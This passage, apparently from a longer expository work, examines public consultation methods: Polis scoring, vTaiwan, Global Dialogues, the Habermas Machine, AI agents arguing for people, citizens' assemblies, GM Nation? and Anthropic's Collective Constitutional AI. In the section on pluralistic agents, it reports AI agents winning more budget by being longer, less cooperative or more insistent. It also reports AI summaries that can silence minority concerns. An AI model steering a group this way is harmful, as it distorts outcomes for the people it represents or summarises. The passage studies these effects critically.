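The island option scores 721/902 × 71/102, or about 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. Immediate release scores 856/902 × 21/102, or about 0.95 × 0.21 = 0.20. More people want immediate release, but the island option scores far higher because most people in both groups accept it.

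The Computational Democracy Project designed the score so that even one small, united group could keep a statement from scoring well. This protects minorities, but it also gives each of their members more influence. One more agree vote for the island from the group of 100 would raise its score about ten times as much as one more from the group of 900. The formula gives this extra influence to any small group, regardless of what the group has at stake.

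Multiplying the groups' approval rates can also favour lopsided support. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, imagine groups of 70 and 30 people and a statement that 60 of the 100 support. If 60 per cent of each group supports it, the product is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. If 30 people from each group support it, the product is 30/70 × 30/30, or 0.43, even though most of the larger group doesn't support it. Remesh, a similar platform, scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. Under that rule, even support scores higher, at 0.6 compared with 0.43.

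A deeper problem is that the score depends on how the software groups people. Suppose it divided the same 1,000 people into two new groups of 500, each mixing members of the original groups. The island might then have 395 supporters in each group and score 0.62, while the immediate release might have 440 in one group and 435 in the other and score 0.76. The immediate release would now win instead of the island, even though no votes had changed.

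Blair and colleagues propose scores that don't rely on a single division of participants. One measures how often each pair of people who support a statement disagree on other statements. A statement scores well if it unites many people who usually vote differently. In tests on French election data and a Polis conversation about Seattle's minimum wage, missing votes affected their scores less than Polis's.

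No formula can determine whether an agreement is worth having. Almost everyone would agree that "the mosquitoes should be safe", but that agreement resolves no dispute. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that a useful search for common ground should look for high approval on the issues that matter most to the discussion. Agreement is also common on Polis, so a convener who announces only that most people agreed with a statement conveys little information. In Gelauff's data, about 82 per cent of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement.

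### What the convener and the software decide

The typical convener in Gelauff's data wrote 23 statements before the conversation opened. About half of the conveners whose policy he could establish used strict moderation, under which nobody sees a new statement until the convener approves it. Participants don't learn whether the convener approved their statements.

The median first visit lasted about four minutes, and fewer than one in ten participants came back. In conversations where new statements kept arriving, the typical participant voted on only 15 per cent of them. Few participants could have seen the whole range of opinion, though the final map may give the impression that they did.

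The final groups in Polis also depend partly on the order of events, because the software updates its map throughout a conversation, starting each time from the previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes of 112 conversations, he got the same number in 70, a higher one in 33 and a lower one in 9. He doesn't claim that his numbers are better, but he advises conveners to run their own analysis afterwards. A finding that "the public divides into two camps" may partly reflect the software.

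Gelauff also describes a randomised trial in which Venkat (2024) showed a nationally representative sample different summaries of opinion. People felt better represented by a summary based on a method from social choice theory than by the one from Polis. Polis is still useful for finding statements worth discussing, but its score is a weak basis for a final decision.

### Uber in Taiwan

Polis owes much of its fame to vTaiwan, a project for involving the public in lawmaking that was set up by g0v, a network of Taiwanese civic technologists. Its best-known case was about Uber, which let people carry paying passengers in their own cars. The first stage took place on Polis, where, according to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws*, Uber's supporters and opponents began writing statements that the other side could accept, on matters such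 as passenger safety and insurance. Academics who studied taxis for the transport ministry took part in the next stage, as the transcript of a public meeting on 27 August 2015 shows (archive.tw, 2015).

The government later created a new kind of taxi that doesn't have to be yellow and that passengers book mainly through an app. In another transcript on archive.tw, a speaker calls this a result of the 2015 consultation. The new taxis could charge more when demand was high, but never less than the metered fare. The scheme still required commercial vehicles and drivers, as an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2016) complained, so it did not legalise the use of private cars.

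It did not end the dispute either. In December 2016 the legislature raised the fines for Uber's drivers to what the company called the highest in the world. Fortune (2016) quotes Uber's complaint that this was "a rushed decision, taken without consultation". Uber then worked through car rental companies until a rule known as the "Uber Clause" banned that too. Taiwan News reports that the rule took effect in June 2019, with fines of up to NT$90,000 (about US$2,850) from October. Uber agreed to supply its technology to the new taxis instead. In a statement, Uber credits several months of talks with the ministry and says this was the second time it had changed its business to suit the government.

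The compromise gave passengers app booking and flexible prices, and it protected taxi drivers from cheaper, unlicensed competition. The consultation probably helped shape it. But Uber complied only after four more years, a threat of heavy fines and private negotiations, so the familiar story that the public wrote Taiwan's Uber law is too simple.

### Did vTaiwan's influence last?

Supporters and critics give very different accounts of the programme. New Public's *How Taiwan is leading the way in digital democracy* credits it with about 200,000 users at its peak and detailed deliberations on 28 issues, 80 per cent of which led to legislative action. Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, a chapter of a book co-written by Audrey Tang, has the same passage. Tang worked on vTaiwan and became Taiwan's digital minister, so the two publications amount to one account by someone with a stake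 in the project.

In *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, Noveck reports a harsher view from Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan. Hsu said it had not been used for a major decision since 2018 and that legislators "don't take it seriously", because the government doesn't have to adopt its recommendations. MIT Technology Review had noted the same weakness when the project was three years old.

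Both accounts could be true, since a project can influence many early laws and then fade. But "legislative action" is a vague measure of success. It doesn't show whether the laws followed what participants had agreed or would have passed anyway.

People still use vTaiwan, but on a much smaller scale. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes a December 2024 consultation on AI regulation in which 104 people voted on Polis and 44 attended a workshop in Taipei. The workshop participants were self-selected, and a group like that may produce excellent ideas but can't show what Taiwan's 23 million people would accept.

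Robbins (2022), in *Let’s Stop Calling Taiwan a “Digital Democracy”*, objects to the label and lists the Uber legislation among the stories that usually appear in admiring articles.

### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project has tried something similar worldwide, asking people about AI roughly every two months. According to its *Global Dialogues*, the company Prolific recruits participants, who spend 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh. There they can answer questions in their own words and vote on what others have written.

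The organisation calls its participants a representative sample of the globe and says it uses stratified sampling, recruiting set numbers of people from different parts of the population. Like the quotas for a citizens' assembly, this can't make up for the absence of people who never volunteer, who in this case include everyone without internet access. Their absence matters especially for questions about AI, because people who answer online surveys for money probably use AI more than their neighbours.

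The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* gives the main findings:

- About 55 per cent of people trust AI chatbots, but only 34 per cent trust the companies that make them.
- Two-thirds use AI for emotional support at least once a month.
- 81 per cent see AI as a valuable educational tool for children, but 87 per cent fear that children will come to depend on it emotionally.
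- 53 per cent expect AI to improve their community's well-being, while 55 per cent expect it to make good jobs harder to find.

Some of the headline figures need careful reading. The index reports that 58 per cent of people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of the same year, reports that 58 per cent think AI could make better decisions for them than local elected representatives. The project's research director, Zarinah Agnew, gives a figure of 37 per cent for a nearly identical question about government representatives. Different wording or different rounds might explain the gap, but none of the three accounts explains it. These figures are not enough to conclude that most people want AI to govern them.

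The accounts also differ on how many people took part in 2025. The index lists seven rounds and more than 6,000 people, while the review lists six rounds and over 10,000. Agnew gives sample sizes of 1,023 and 1,024 for individual questions. If those are typical, six rounds would have about 6,100 participants and seven about 7,200, which fits only the lower total. The review may have included other exercises, such as a separate study of political bias with about 1,000 people, but that alone wouldn't explain the difference. Until the organisation publishes a breakdown, "more than 6,000" is the safer figure, though it may count some people twice if they joined more than one round.

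Most of these findings describe experiences, expectations and trust. They are useful to anyone deciding what AI is for, but they aren't yet a statement of shared values. For example, someone who trusts a chatbot more than a politician may still hold that only elected people should make laws.

### The Habermas Machine

Voting on short statements works only if someone has already written a good one. In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* in the journal Science. They describe a system that writes the statements itself. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that legitimate decisions depend on free and reasoned discussion. It works like this:

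1. A small group of people, typically about five, each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common position.
3. A second model predicts from each person's written opinion how she would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The participants read a winning draft and criticise it, and the system uses their criticisms to write and select a revised version.

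If one draft beats every other head to head, the voting rule, known as the Schulze method, chooses it. The rule can also resolve cycles like Ana, Ben and Carla's. But the first votes it counts are the model's predictions. Suppose three of the five people prefer draft A and two prefer draft B, and the model predicts each person's preference correctly 80 per cent of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the system will pick A only about 65 per cent of the time, compared with about 94 per cent when all five prefer A. The system is therefore least reliable when the group is most divided, so it is important that participants can criticise the result.

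More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time, and outside judges rated the machine's statements clearer, more informative and fairer. Participants' opinions also moved closer together, which didn't happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator. The researchers got similar results in an online version of a citizens' assembly.

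A preference of 56 to 44 is a real but modest advantage, and it measures only one part of a mediator's job. The human mediators in this comparison wrote statements from written opinions, whereas a mediator who meets people in person can ask what someone meant, notice who has gone quiet and stop a bully. The machine did none of that, and it didn't check facts.

Another worry is that the researchers trained the system to win approval, and people may approve of a statement because it is accurate, because it reads well, or because it is too vague to offend anyone. Support for the majority position grew after deliberation, which could mean either that the majority had better arguments or that the minority gave way to a polished text. The researchers did find that revised statements took up the minority's criticisms, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

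A later experiment shows how easy it can be to agree on wording. Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 discussions in which AI agents, speaking for simulated people, worked out a policy on swarms of AI systems while another AI wrote the drafts. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. But when the researchers had the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, real disagreements appeared. These agents were not people, but human committees can follow the same pattern, approving a mission statement and then fighting over the money.

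Several statements may also serve a group better than one. Anthis and colleagues cite a method called generative social choice, in which a language model helps produce a short list of statements that represents different opinions in proportion to their support. The list preserves disagreements that a single statement would hide.

### When an AI summarises what people said

Summaries raise some of the same problems even when nobody is trying to reach agreement. Suppose 1,000 people comment on the mosquito plan, and 30 of them fish in the marshes and report that an earlier spraying programme killed their fish. A language model might summarise the comments as "Most people support a careful release, though some raised environmental concerns." The summary is true, but it leaves out the report that spraying killed fish, which is the claim the government most needs to investigate.

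A summary can also turn an angry objection into a mild concern, or make a weak argument sound stronger. The model's own leanings may affect these choices. Anthis and colleagues cite studies where leading models reflected a fairly narrow range of human values, and where AI agents assigned political positions drifted towards the model's own views as they debated. Using a second model to check the first may not help much, since the Collective Intelligence Project found that language models acting as judges are fragile and prone to bias.

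Organisers can link each sentence of a summary to the comments behind it so that anyone can check it. They can also feed in the comments in a different order, or use a different model, to see whether the main points change. Above all, they should show the summary to the people it describes and compare approval across groups. If 85 per cent of the public but only 30 per cent of the marsh fishermen think it reports their views fairly, an overall approval rate would hide the problem. Organisers still need to check the summary against the comments, because people can approve of a summary that flatters them.

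### Agents that argue for people

Anthis and colleagues then tested *pluralistic agents*, AI systems that each interview one person and argue on that person's behalf in a discussion. The idea is attractive because nobody has time to join every debate that affects them, whereas an agent could join hundreds, including highly technical ones.

The main experiment tested three ways for 746 people in the United States to help divide a budget among priorities for AI safety. In the first, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In the second, an agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget by itself. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average satisfaction was 7.6 when they took part themselves, 6.9 when an agent took their place and 6.1 with the single AI.

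The researchers say that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly, as measured by a longer questionnaire. On the simple scale above, agents closed just over half of the gap. People rated having an agent about as fair as taking part themselves.

But nobody in the experiment talked to another person. Participants who took part directly argued with four AI agents, which some found hard to keep up with. Opinion split evenly when people were asked to compare the agents with a discussion among humans, but they had just tried the agents and had to imagine the discussion. They also had nothing at stake, since no real money depended on the budgets.

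The researchers used 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people to find out what gives an agent influence. They measured how close the final budget came to what the agent's person wanted. If that person wanted to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group chose 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, and subtracting that from 100 gives a similarity of 80.

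Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for specific amounts. Speaking later also helped. Telling an agent to argue more logically made no significant difference. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those built on four other models, and agents built on Mistral Large had less.

These results raise concerns about fairness. If agents make real decisions, people will learn to send stubborn, long-winded ones, and those who can afford a better model may get more of what they want. Four out of five participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation. One felt that their agent had been "steamrolled", which in a real decision could mean losing a budget unfairly. Organisers could require everyone to use the same model and limit how much each agent may say, but it would be harder to stop people telling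 their agents not to compromise.

### Could prediction replace asking?

A cheaper option is to have a language model predict people's answers instead of asking them. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early language model, short descriptions of real people who had answered American election surveys. Its predictions of how groups of them had voted were often close. However, when Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT imitate survey respondents, its answers looked realistic on average but varied too little, and small changes in the instructions could alter the results.

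Richer information about each person helps simulations predict their answers. Park and colleagues (2024) built simulations of about 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews, and these matched about 69 per cent of people's answers to a standard social survey. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only about 81 per cent of their own earlier answers, so the simulations were 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves. Today's models are much stronger than the ones in these studies and may well do better.

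High accuracy isn't enough, though, because the pattern of errors also matters. Suppose 520 of 1,000 people support the release and 480 oppose it. One model misclassifies a tenth of the people on each side. It is wrong about 100 people, but it predicts 516 supporters and so gets the majority right. A second model misclassifies a tenth of supporters but no opponents. It is wrong about only 52 people, yet it predicts 468 supporters and gets the majority wrong. As in Condorcet's theorem, errors that all lean the same way don't cancel out.

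Errors of this kind are most likely for people who are poorly represented in the model's training data, and consultations often already miss the same people. They are also likely for new technologies, which hardly anyone has discussed yet. The Collective Intelligence Project is building tests that compare models' predictions with real answers from Global Dialogues, by group and country. These tests are a sensible use of the data, but they require continued surveys, because last year's answers can't show whether a model predicts this year's opinions.

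People also change their minds when they take part. In the experiment with pluralistic agents, those who joined the discussion shifted their preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 for those who had an agent. Some of this movement may have been random variation, since people rarely give the same answer twice. But even a perfect prediction of what someone thinks before a discussion may be a poor guide to what she will think after it, because a model would have to predict the effect of arguments that nobody has made yet.

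Even if it could do that, its forecast would have no more authority than the election forecast that Heidari and Mohseni describe. Simulated respondents are better for preparing a consultation than for replacing one. An organiser could use them to find confusing questions or to guess which groups might object to a draft. The organiser could then invite those groups to speak, which would let them correct anything the model got wrong about them.

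## What changes when people deliberate before they decide?

Organisers usually have to hold a discussion to find out what people would think after it. They mostly use one of three formats: the citizens' assembly, the Danish consensus conference or the deliberative poll.

### How the three formats work

Members of a citizens' assembly hear experts and interest groups, question them, talk in small groups with a facilitator, draft recommendations and then vote on them. In *Reflections from the Chair*, Ni Shuilleabhain (2026) describes Ireland's assembly on biodiversity loss, which she chaired and which met for an opening day, an optional field trip and five full weekends between May 2022 and January 2023. The government chose the topic, and a two-step lottery selected 99 members who matched the population. The members voted by secret ballot, and the totals show how far a cross-section of the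 public agreed after months of study, although 99 people are too few to reveal small differences in opinion.

The Danish Board of Technology, which advised parliament, held the first consensus conference in 1987. Usually, the Board invited a random sample of adults to apply and chose a varied panel of about 14 from those who did. Over two weekends, the panel read briefing papers, wrote the questions it wanted answered and helped choose the experts. The experts then answered the questions at a public conference lasting three or four days, where the panel cross-examined them. Afterwards, the panel wrote a joint report and read it aloud to the experts, journalists and politicians. The experts could correct factual mistakes but not the conclusions. Fourteen people can't represent a whole country, and the search for consensus may hide disagreement, but the report shows which questions matter to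 lay people once they understand a technology.

A deliberative poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, surveys the same random sample of people before and after a weekend of discussion. Over the weekend, participants meet in small groups with trained moderators and agree on questions to put to experts with competing views. They then answer the second survey in private, without voting or issuing a joint statement. Their answers give the best estimate of what the whole public would think if it had the same chance to learn. But participants don't write proposals, so they can only react to the options the organisers thought of.

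### Britain asks everyone about GM crops

Britain held a consensus conference on plant biotechnology in 1994, and its 16 panellists gave the technology cautious support. Public concern grew in the late 1990s, after North American soya arrived with genetically modified (GM) and ordinary beans mixed together. By 2003 the government had to decide whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially, and it invited the whole country to discuss it.

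The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* describes how this debate, GM Nation?, worked. Workshops with members of the public first identified the issues people cared about. Six regional meetings then led to hundreds of local ones, open to anyone. People could also complete a feedback form, and 36,557 did in six weeks.

The people who filled in the forms were overwhelmingly hostile to GM. According to the official analysis, reprinted on a campaign site in GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), 54 per cent of respondents never wanted GM crops grown in the United Kingdom, and only 8 per cent were happy to eat GM food.

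But the respondents had chosen to take part. *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* (Coghlan, 2003) reports that observers at the meetings counted five opponents for every person who was neutral or in favour, and that groups opposed to GM had urged their members to attend. The organisers checked 200 of the written answers for coordinated responses and found three people who had copied out the same list of questions. That check could not detect people who answered a campaign's call in their own words.

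Collecting more forms doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 36 per cent of a million people oppose GM food. If one in 500 opponents sends in a form, but only one in 3,500 of the others does, the organisers receive 720 forms from opponents and about 183 from everyone else, so opponents make up 80 per cent of the replies. Collecting ten times as many forms in the same way wouldn't change that percentage.

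The organisers had foreseen the difficulty and recruited ten "narrow-but-deep" groups, a total of 77 people. They left out anyone who already knew a lot about GM or was involved in the controversy. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and its members looked into the subject between meetings. The group members shared many of the active participants' worries but were much less certain. They wanted to delay GM crops, whereas just over half of the active participants wanted to rule them out for good. They also thought that GM might help developing countries, which most active participants denied.

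Over the two weeks, members of these groups became more convinced of GM's medical benefits and more worried about its risks. The debate's steering board concluded that people's attitudes harden as they engage with the subject. The evidence for this is weak because the sample was small (77 people) and there was no comparison group. Most participants also relied on second-hand accounts of research, often from interested parties. Among the people who sent in forms, those who were more engaged were more hostile, but their hostility may have led them to engage.

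A survey provided a better check on the forms. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports interviews with a nationally representative sample of 1,363 people just after the debate. It found 36 per cent against GM food, 13 per cent in favour and 39 per cent neither. In the survey, 85 per cent thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health, close to the 93 per cent on the forms. But 56 per cent thought GM crops could help developing countries, compared with 13 per cent on the forms. The open debate had brought out a worry that most of the country shared, but understated how many people also saw some good in the technology. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, the debate's official evaluators, called the process innovative but flawed.

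The government announced its decision in March 2004. According to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 2004), Environment Secretary Margaret Beckett opposed growing GM beet and oilseed rape the way farmers had grown them in field trials, but agreed in principle to one GM maize, with conditions. These decisions followed the trials' findings on farmland wildlife. John Whittingdale, a Conservative, asked what the point of the debate had been if the government ignored the 90 per cent of the public who opposed the crops. Beckett replied that nobody had intended the debate as a referendum.

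Whittingdale was wrong to treat the forms as an opinion poll, but the government had promised to take the public's views into account. People had said they distrusted the companies and expected them to take most of the benefits, and a wildlife trial can't address that concern. Bayer CropScience withdrew the maize within weeks, blaming the conditions, so it never went into commercial use in Britain.

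### Forty people and AI in French-speaking Switzerland

In 2025 EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, recruited a citizens' assembly on AI by lottery instead of open invitation. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the people contacted, 734 answered a survey, and 177 of those offered to spend four days discussing AI. The organisers then chose 40 of these volunteers by a lottery weighted to balance the group.

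| | Survey (734) | Volunteers (177) | Assembly (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Left (0–3 on a scale of 0 to 10) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Right (8–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The weighting removed the surplus of graduates among the volunteers but only partly corrected the shortage of people on the right. Only 37 members placed themselves on the political scale, so the last figure in the table represents three people. Nine out of ten people never replied, and EPFL thinks the technical subject put off some who felt they knew too little about AI.

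The assembly met over two weekends in November 2025. On the first day, members agreed rules for their discussions, heard an introduction to AI and met two members of the national parliament. On the second day, they heard more experts and grouped their concerns into eight clusters. The next weekend, they reduced these to five issues and split into five working groups to write objectives. On the last day, they drafted proposals and debated them together, voting where they had to choose, while the organisers edited the text on a large screen in front of everyone.

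The main proposals were:

- *The state:* create a federal office for AI and provide lasting funds for AI research.
- *Access and education:* teach people to use AI responsibly, and spend more on sport, theatre and other activities that bring people together in person.
- *Work:* tax companies whose AI causes lasting job losses, and help workers to change careers.
- *Traceability:* label work made by humans, and let authors refuse to have AI use their work.
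- *Responsible practices:* set up an independent body to audit AI, and a federal task force on cybercrime.

The organisers count 20 proposals, but their final text numbers only 19. They publish no vote totals, so a politician deciding whether to propose the tax, for example, can't tell whether nearly everyone supported it or only a narrow majority. Members didn't say what the government should cut to pay for a new office, more research and more theatre. The simulated committees that Anthis and colleagues studied agreed just as easily until they had to divide a fixed budget.

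The survey respondents' priorities differed somewhat from the assembly's. Respondents could pick up to two aims for Swiss AI policy. According to EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, 68 per cent of them chose data protection, but preventing unemployment and supporting workers received only 9 per cent of all choices. The assembly made work one of its five issues and included data protection in another. Discussion may have made jobs seem more important, but members could also choose five issues, while respondents could choose only two aims. The label for human-made work is a clearer contribution from the assembly, because the survey's list of aims contained nothing quite like it.

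### Going back and forth in Camden

GM Nation? reached many people but gave few of them much time to think, and the Swiss assembly did the opposite. In Camden, a London borough, the think tank Demos and its partners designed a trial to combine the two. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes four phases:

1. Over 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed care and support.
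2. Forty-one of them, chosen at random to reflect the borough's population, discussed adult social care in three online sessions.
3. All residents could respond to the ideas that had come out of the discussions so far.
4. The smaller group would meet again to consider the responses and reach conclusions.

The third phase was still under way when Demos described the trial in January 2026. The design would suit a technology, although this trial's topic was not one. Assembly members learn things that other people haven't, so their conclusions may surprise everyone else. If Camden's residents reject an idea, the 41 can find out whether they failed to explain it or overlooked a good objection. The design still allows self-selection, because the 41 came from people who had answered the first question and residents choose whether to respond in the third phase.

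Demos also tested whether small groups could manage without a facilitator, since putting all 1,200 residents in groups of eight would have required 150 facilitators. In some sessions, participants ran their own discussions and software prompted anyone who hadn't spoken. Between 83 and 93 per cent felt they had opportunities to share their views, but an average satisfaction score can hide people who barely speak. There were many silences, and one participant noticed two people who "hardly said a word", apparently because they were nervous.

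### How much opinions move, and for how long

Deliberation can change opinions a great deal. At the first deliberative poll, held in Manchester in 1994, the share of participants who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57 to 38 per cent. Across the Texas electricity polls, the share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent on average.

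Other causes, such as the news that week, may explain some of any change, so the best studies also survey people who stay at home. Suppose belief in prison had fallen from 57 to 53 per cent among similar people who didn't attend. We would then attribute 15 points of the 19-point fall among attendees to deliberation.

America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of more than 500 registered voters, had a control group of this kind. Fishkin and colleagues (2021) found that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Democrats became less keen on some expensive programmes.

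Deliberation seems to change people's minds most about unfamiliar subjects. Farrar and colleagues (2010) ran an experiment in a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, where participants discussed expanding the local airport and sharing tax revenue between towns. Half started with one topic and half with the other, which let the researchers separate the effect of each discussion. Discussing revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, changed opinions much more than discussing the airport, a well-known local controversy. List and colleagues found a similar pattern in people's rankings.

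Participants also usually score higher on factual quizzes after deliberating. The gain varies, and organisers use different quizzes, so no single figure summarises it. Part of the gain reflects only that people read the briefing papers.

Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) tracked the members of a small citizens' jury in Australia and found that their attitudes changed more while they were learning about the issue than during the formal discussion. One small jury can't show that this is true in general, but if it is, whoever selects the information has more influence than whoever chairs the discussion.

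There is less evidence on whether the changes last. Hough and Park (2002) followed up the Manchester poll and reported that participants' views on crime and punishment still differed from their original ones ten months later. Fishkin and colleagues (2024) found that participants in America in One Room voted differently from the control group a year after the event, and attributed this to greater political engagement. These studies are good evidence that a weekend of deliberation can have lasting effects, but they don't show that people keep every opinion they formed there.

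Even lasting changes affect only those who took part. In October 1999 almost three-quarters of the participants in an Australian deliberative poll ended up supporting the proposed republic. Two weeks later only 45 per cent of voters supported it in the referendum.

### When like-minded people talk

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion often makes groups more extreme. In 2005 he, David Schkade and Reid Hastie asked liberals from Boulder, Colorado, and conservatives from Colorado Springs to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups with others from their own city. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, even when they gave their opinions anonymously. Members of each group also agreed with one another more than before.

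Conformity alone doesn't explain why groups polarise. Suppose three people rate their support for a policy at 6, 7 and 8 out of 10. If they only moved towards one another, they would all end up at 7. In a polarised group, the average moves, perhaps to 8. Sunstein gives several reasons for this shift. Members of a like-minded group mostly know arguments for their own side, so each member hears new reasons for what she already believes. People also want the others to think well of them, and they become more confident when others agree.

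Deliberative polls rarely have this effect. Luskin and colleagues (2022) examined 2,601 small-group discussions of an issue from 21 polls and found no regular or strong tendency towards extremes. If anything, the groups became slightly more moderate. This doesn't contradict the Colorado result, because deliberative polls mix people at random, give them balanced information and provide moderators.

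Two experiments in Finland help show which of these differences matters. Grönlund and colleagues (2015) put people with similar views on immigration into groups with facilitators and rules for respectful discussion. The groups did not polarise, and people who had been hostile to immigration became more tolerant even among others who shared their view. Strandberg and colleagues (2019) then compared like-minded groups with and without such rules. Only the groups without rules became more extreme. Good facilitation can therefore prevent much of the polarisation even when a group isn't mixed. This is encouraging for organisers who want people from a minority to talk among themselves before joining a larger assembly.

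The hostility at the GM Nation? meetings probably came mainly from who turned up, rather than from polarisation during discussion. Polarisation seemed likely because opponents outnumbered everyone else five to one. But people who had attended a meeting gave much the same answers on their forms as people who had not, and nearly three-quarters of all respondents said the debate had left their views unchanged.

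### How organisers can steer the result

An organiser can influence a deliberation through what participants read beforehand. In an experiment by Druckman and Nelson (2003), participants read one of two articles about limiting campaign donations. One presented the limits as a matter of free speech, and the other as a way to curb special interests. The articles moved people's opinions in opposite directions. This effect disappeared when people who had read different articles talked to one another, but remained when everyone in a group had read the same article.

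In most assemblies, all the members hear the same speakers, just as the members of those groups had all read the same article. If the speakers leave something out, there may be nobody in the room who can supply it.

The framing of the task matters too. Camden's council asked residents what would matter most to them in care, which invites a list of hopes. Asking what the council should cut to pay for care would have started a different conversation. In GM Nation?, the government gave the science and the economics to separate reviews, although many people's objections concerned who would profit and whether they could trust the regulators' science.

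The Swiss assembly shows how hard it can be to tell whether the choice of experts influenced members' conclusions. Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the EPFL AI Center, gave the opening lecture and spoke again the next day. The members later recommended long-term funding for AI research, naming as examples EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped build. They also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end. This does not prove that anyone steered them. A survey before the assembly found that people trusted universities more than any other organisation to develop AI responsibly, and learning about a technology may well reduce unfounded fears.

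The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. This is reassuring about how the staff behaved, but people can't easily notice an argument that nobody presented. EPFL handed the design and facilitation to Demoscan, an outside association, which is a useful safeguard. It would have been even better if critics of AI research funding had also helped choose the speakers.

Other formats have similar safeguards. Deliberative polls usually have an advisory group from rival camps check the briefing papers before participants read them. Danish panels could ask for experts whom the organisers had not suggested. Ireland normally appoints a chair who is independent of the government to lead its assemblies. It also streams their sessions live so outsiders can notice what is missing, although people may be less willing to admit doubts on camera. Facilitators can influence a group by deciding who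 speaks next or how to summarise a point, so organisers should rotate them between tables and let members correct the written record.

The most convincing test would be to run two assemblies on the same question, selecting members the same way but using different organisers and experts. If both proposed a tax on companies whose AI destroys jobs, the idea probably wouldn't depend on who gave the lectures. If only one did, politicians would have good reason to look at what that assembly had heard. A second assembly roughly doubles the cost, so this makes sense mainly for decisions that are hard to reverse.

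## What happened when AI companies asked the public which values to follow?

Governments, universities and charities organised most of the exercises described so far. Since 2022, several AI companies have also asked the public how their products should behave. A company can act on the answers faster than a parliament can, because it can change its product without passing a law. But the company also writes the question, interprets the answers and decides whether to use them. To see how much influence the public had, we need to follow each exercise from the question to any change in the product.

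### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, developed a training method called Constitutional AI. For each prompt, a grader model picks which of two possible answers better fits a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive". Anthropic then trains Claude to give the kind of answer the grader picks. In 2023, Claude's constitution had 58 principles, which Anthropic's staff chose, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

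That year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public use Polis to propose principles and vote on them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* explains that the approach is attractive because, if written principles steer a model directly, the public can steer it by writing them. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the experiment, in which staff had to make decisions at every stage.

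| Stage | Result | What staff decided |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 1,002 US adults | Which public to ask, and whom to screen out |
| Opening statements | 21 examples | Which values to show people first |
| Moderation | 1,127 statements cut to 275 | Which were duplicates, hateful, irrelevant or unworkable |
| Selection | 95 distinct ideas | How much agreement a statement needed |
| Merging and rewording | 75 principles | Which statements meant the same thing, and how to phrase them |
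| Training | Two models to compare | Which prompts to use, and how much weight to give harmlessness |

The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the recruitment firm didn't track. Staff also limited it to people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, people had submitted nonsense. Huang and colleagues assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But many people who have heard of a product never discuss it, so the filter probably excluded far more than the other 42 per cent.

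The 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, although both organisations report an average of 34. By either figure, the average participant voted on no more than about one in seven of the 275 statements that passed moderation.

Huang and colleagues think the 21 opening statements made little difference, since only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. There is some reason to doubt this, because at least nine of the 21 reappear in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), either nearly word for word or merged with similar statements. Staff had taken five of those nine from the company's own constitution. Participants did vote for them and might have proposed the same ideas unprompted, but Anthropic had itself suggested some of the ideas on which it and the public appear to agree.

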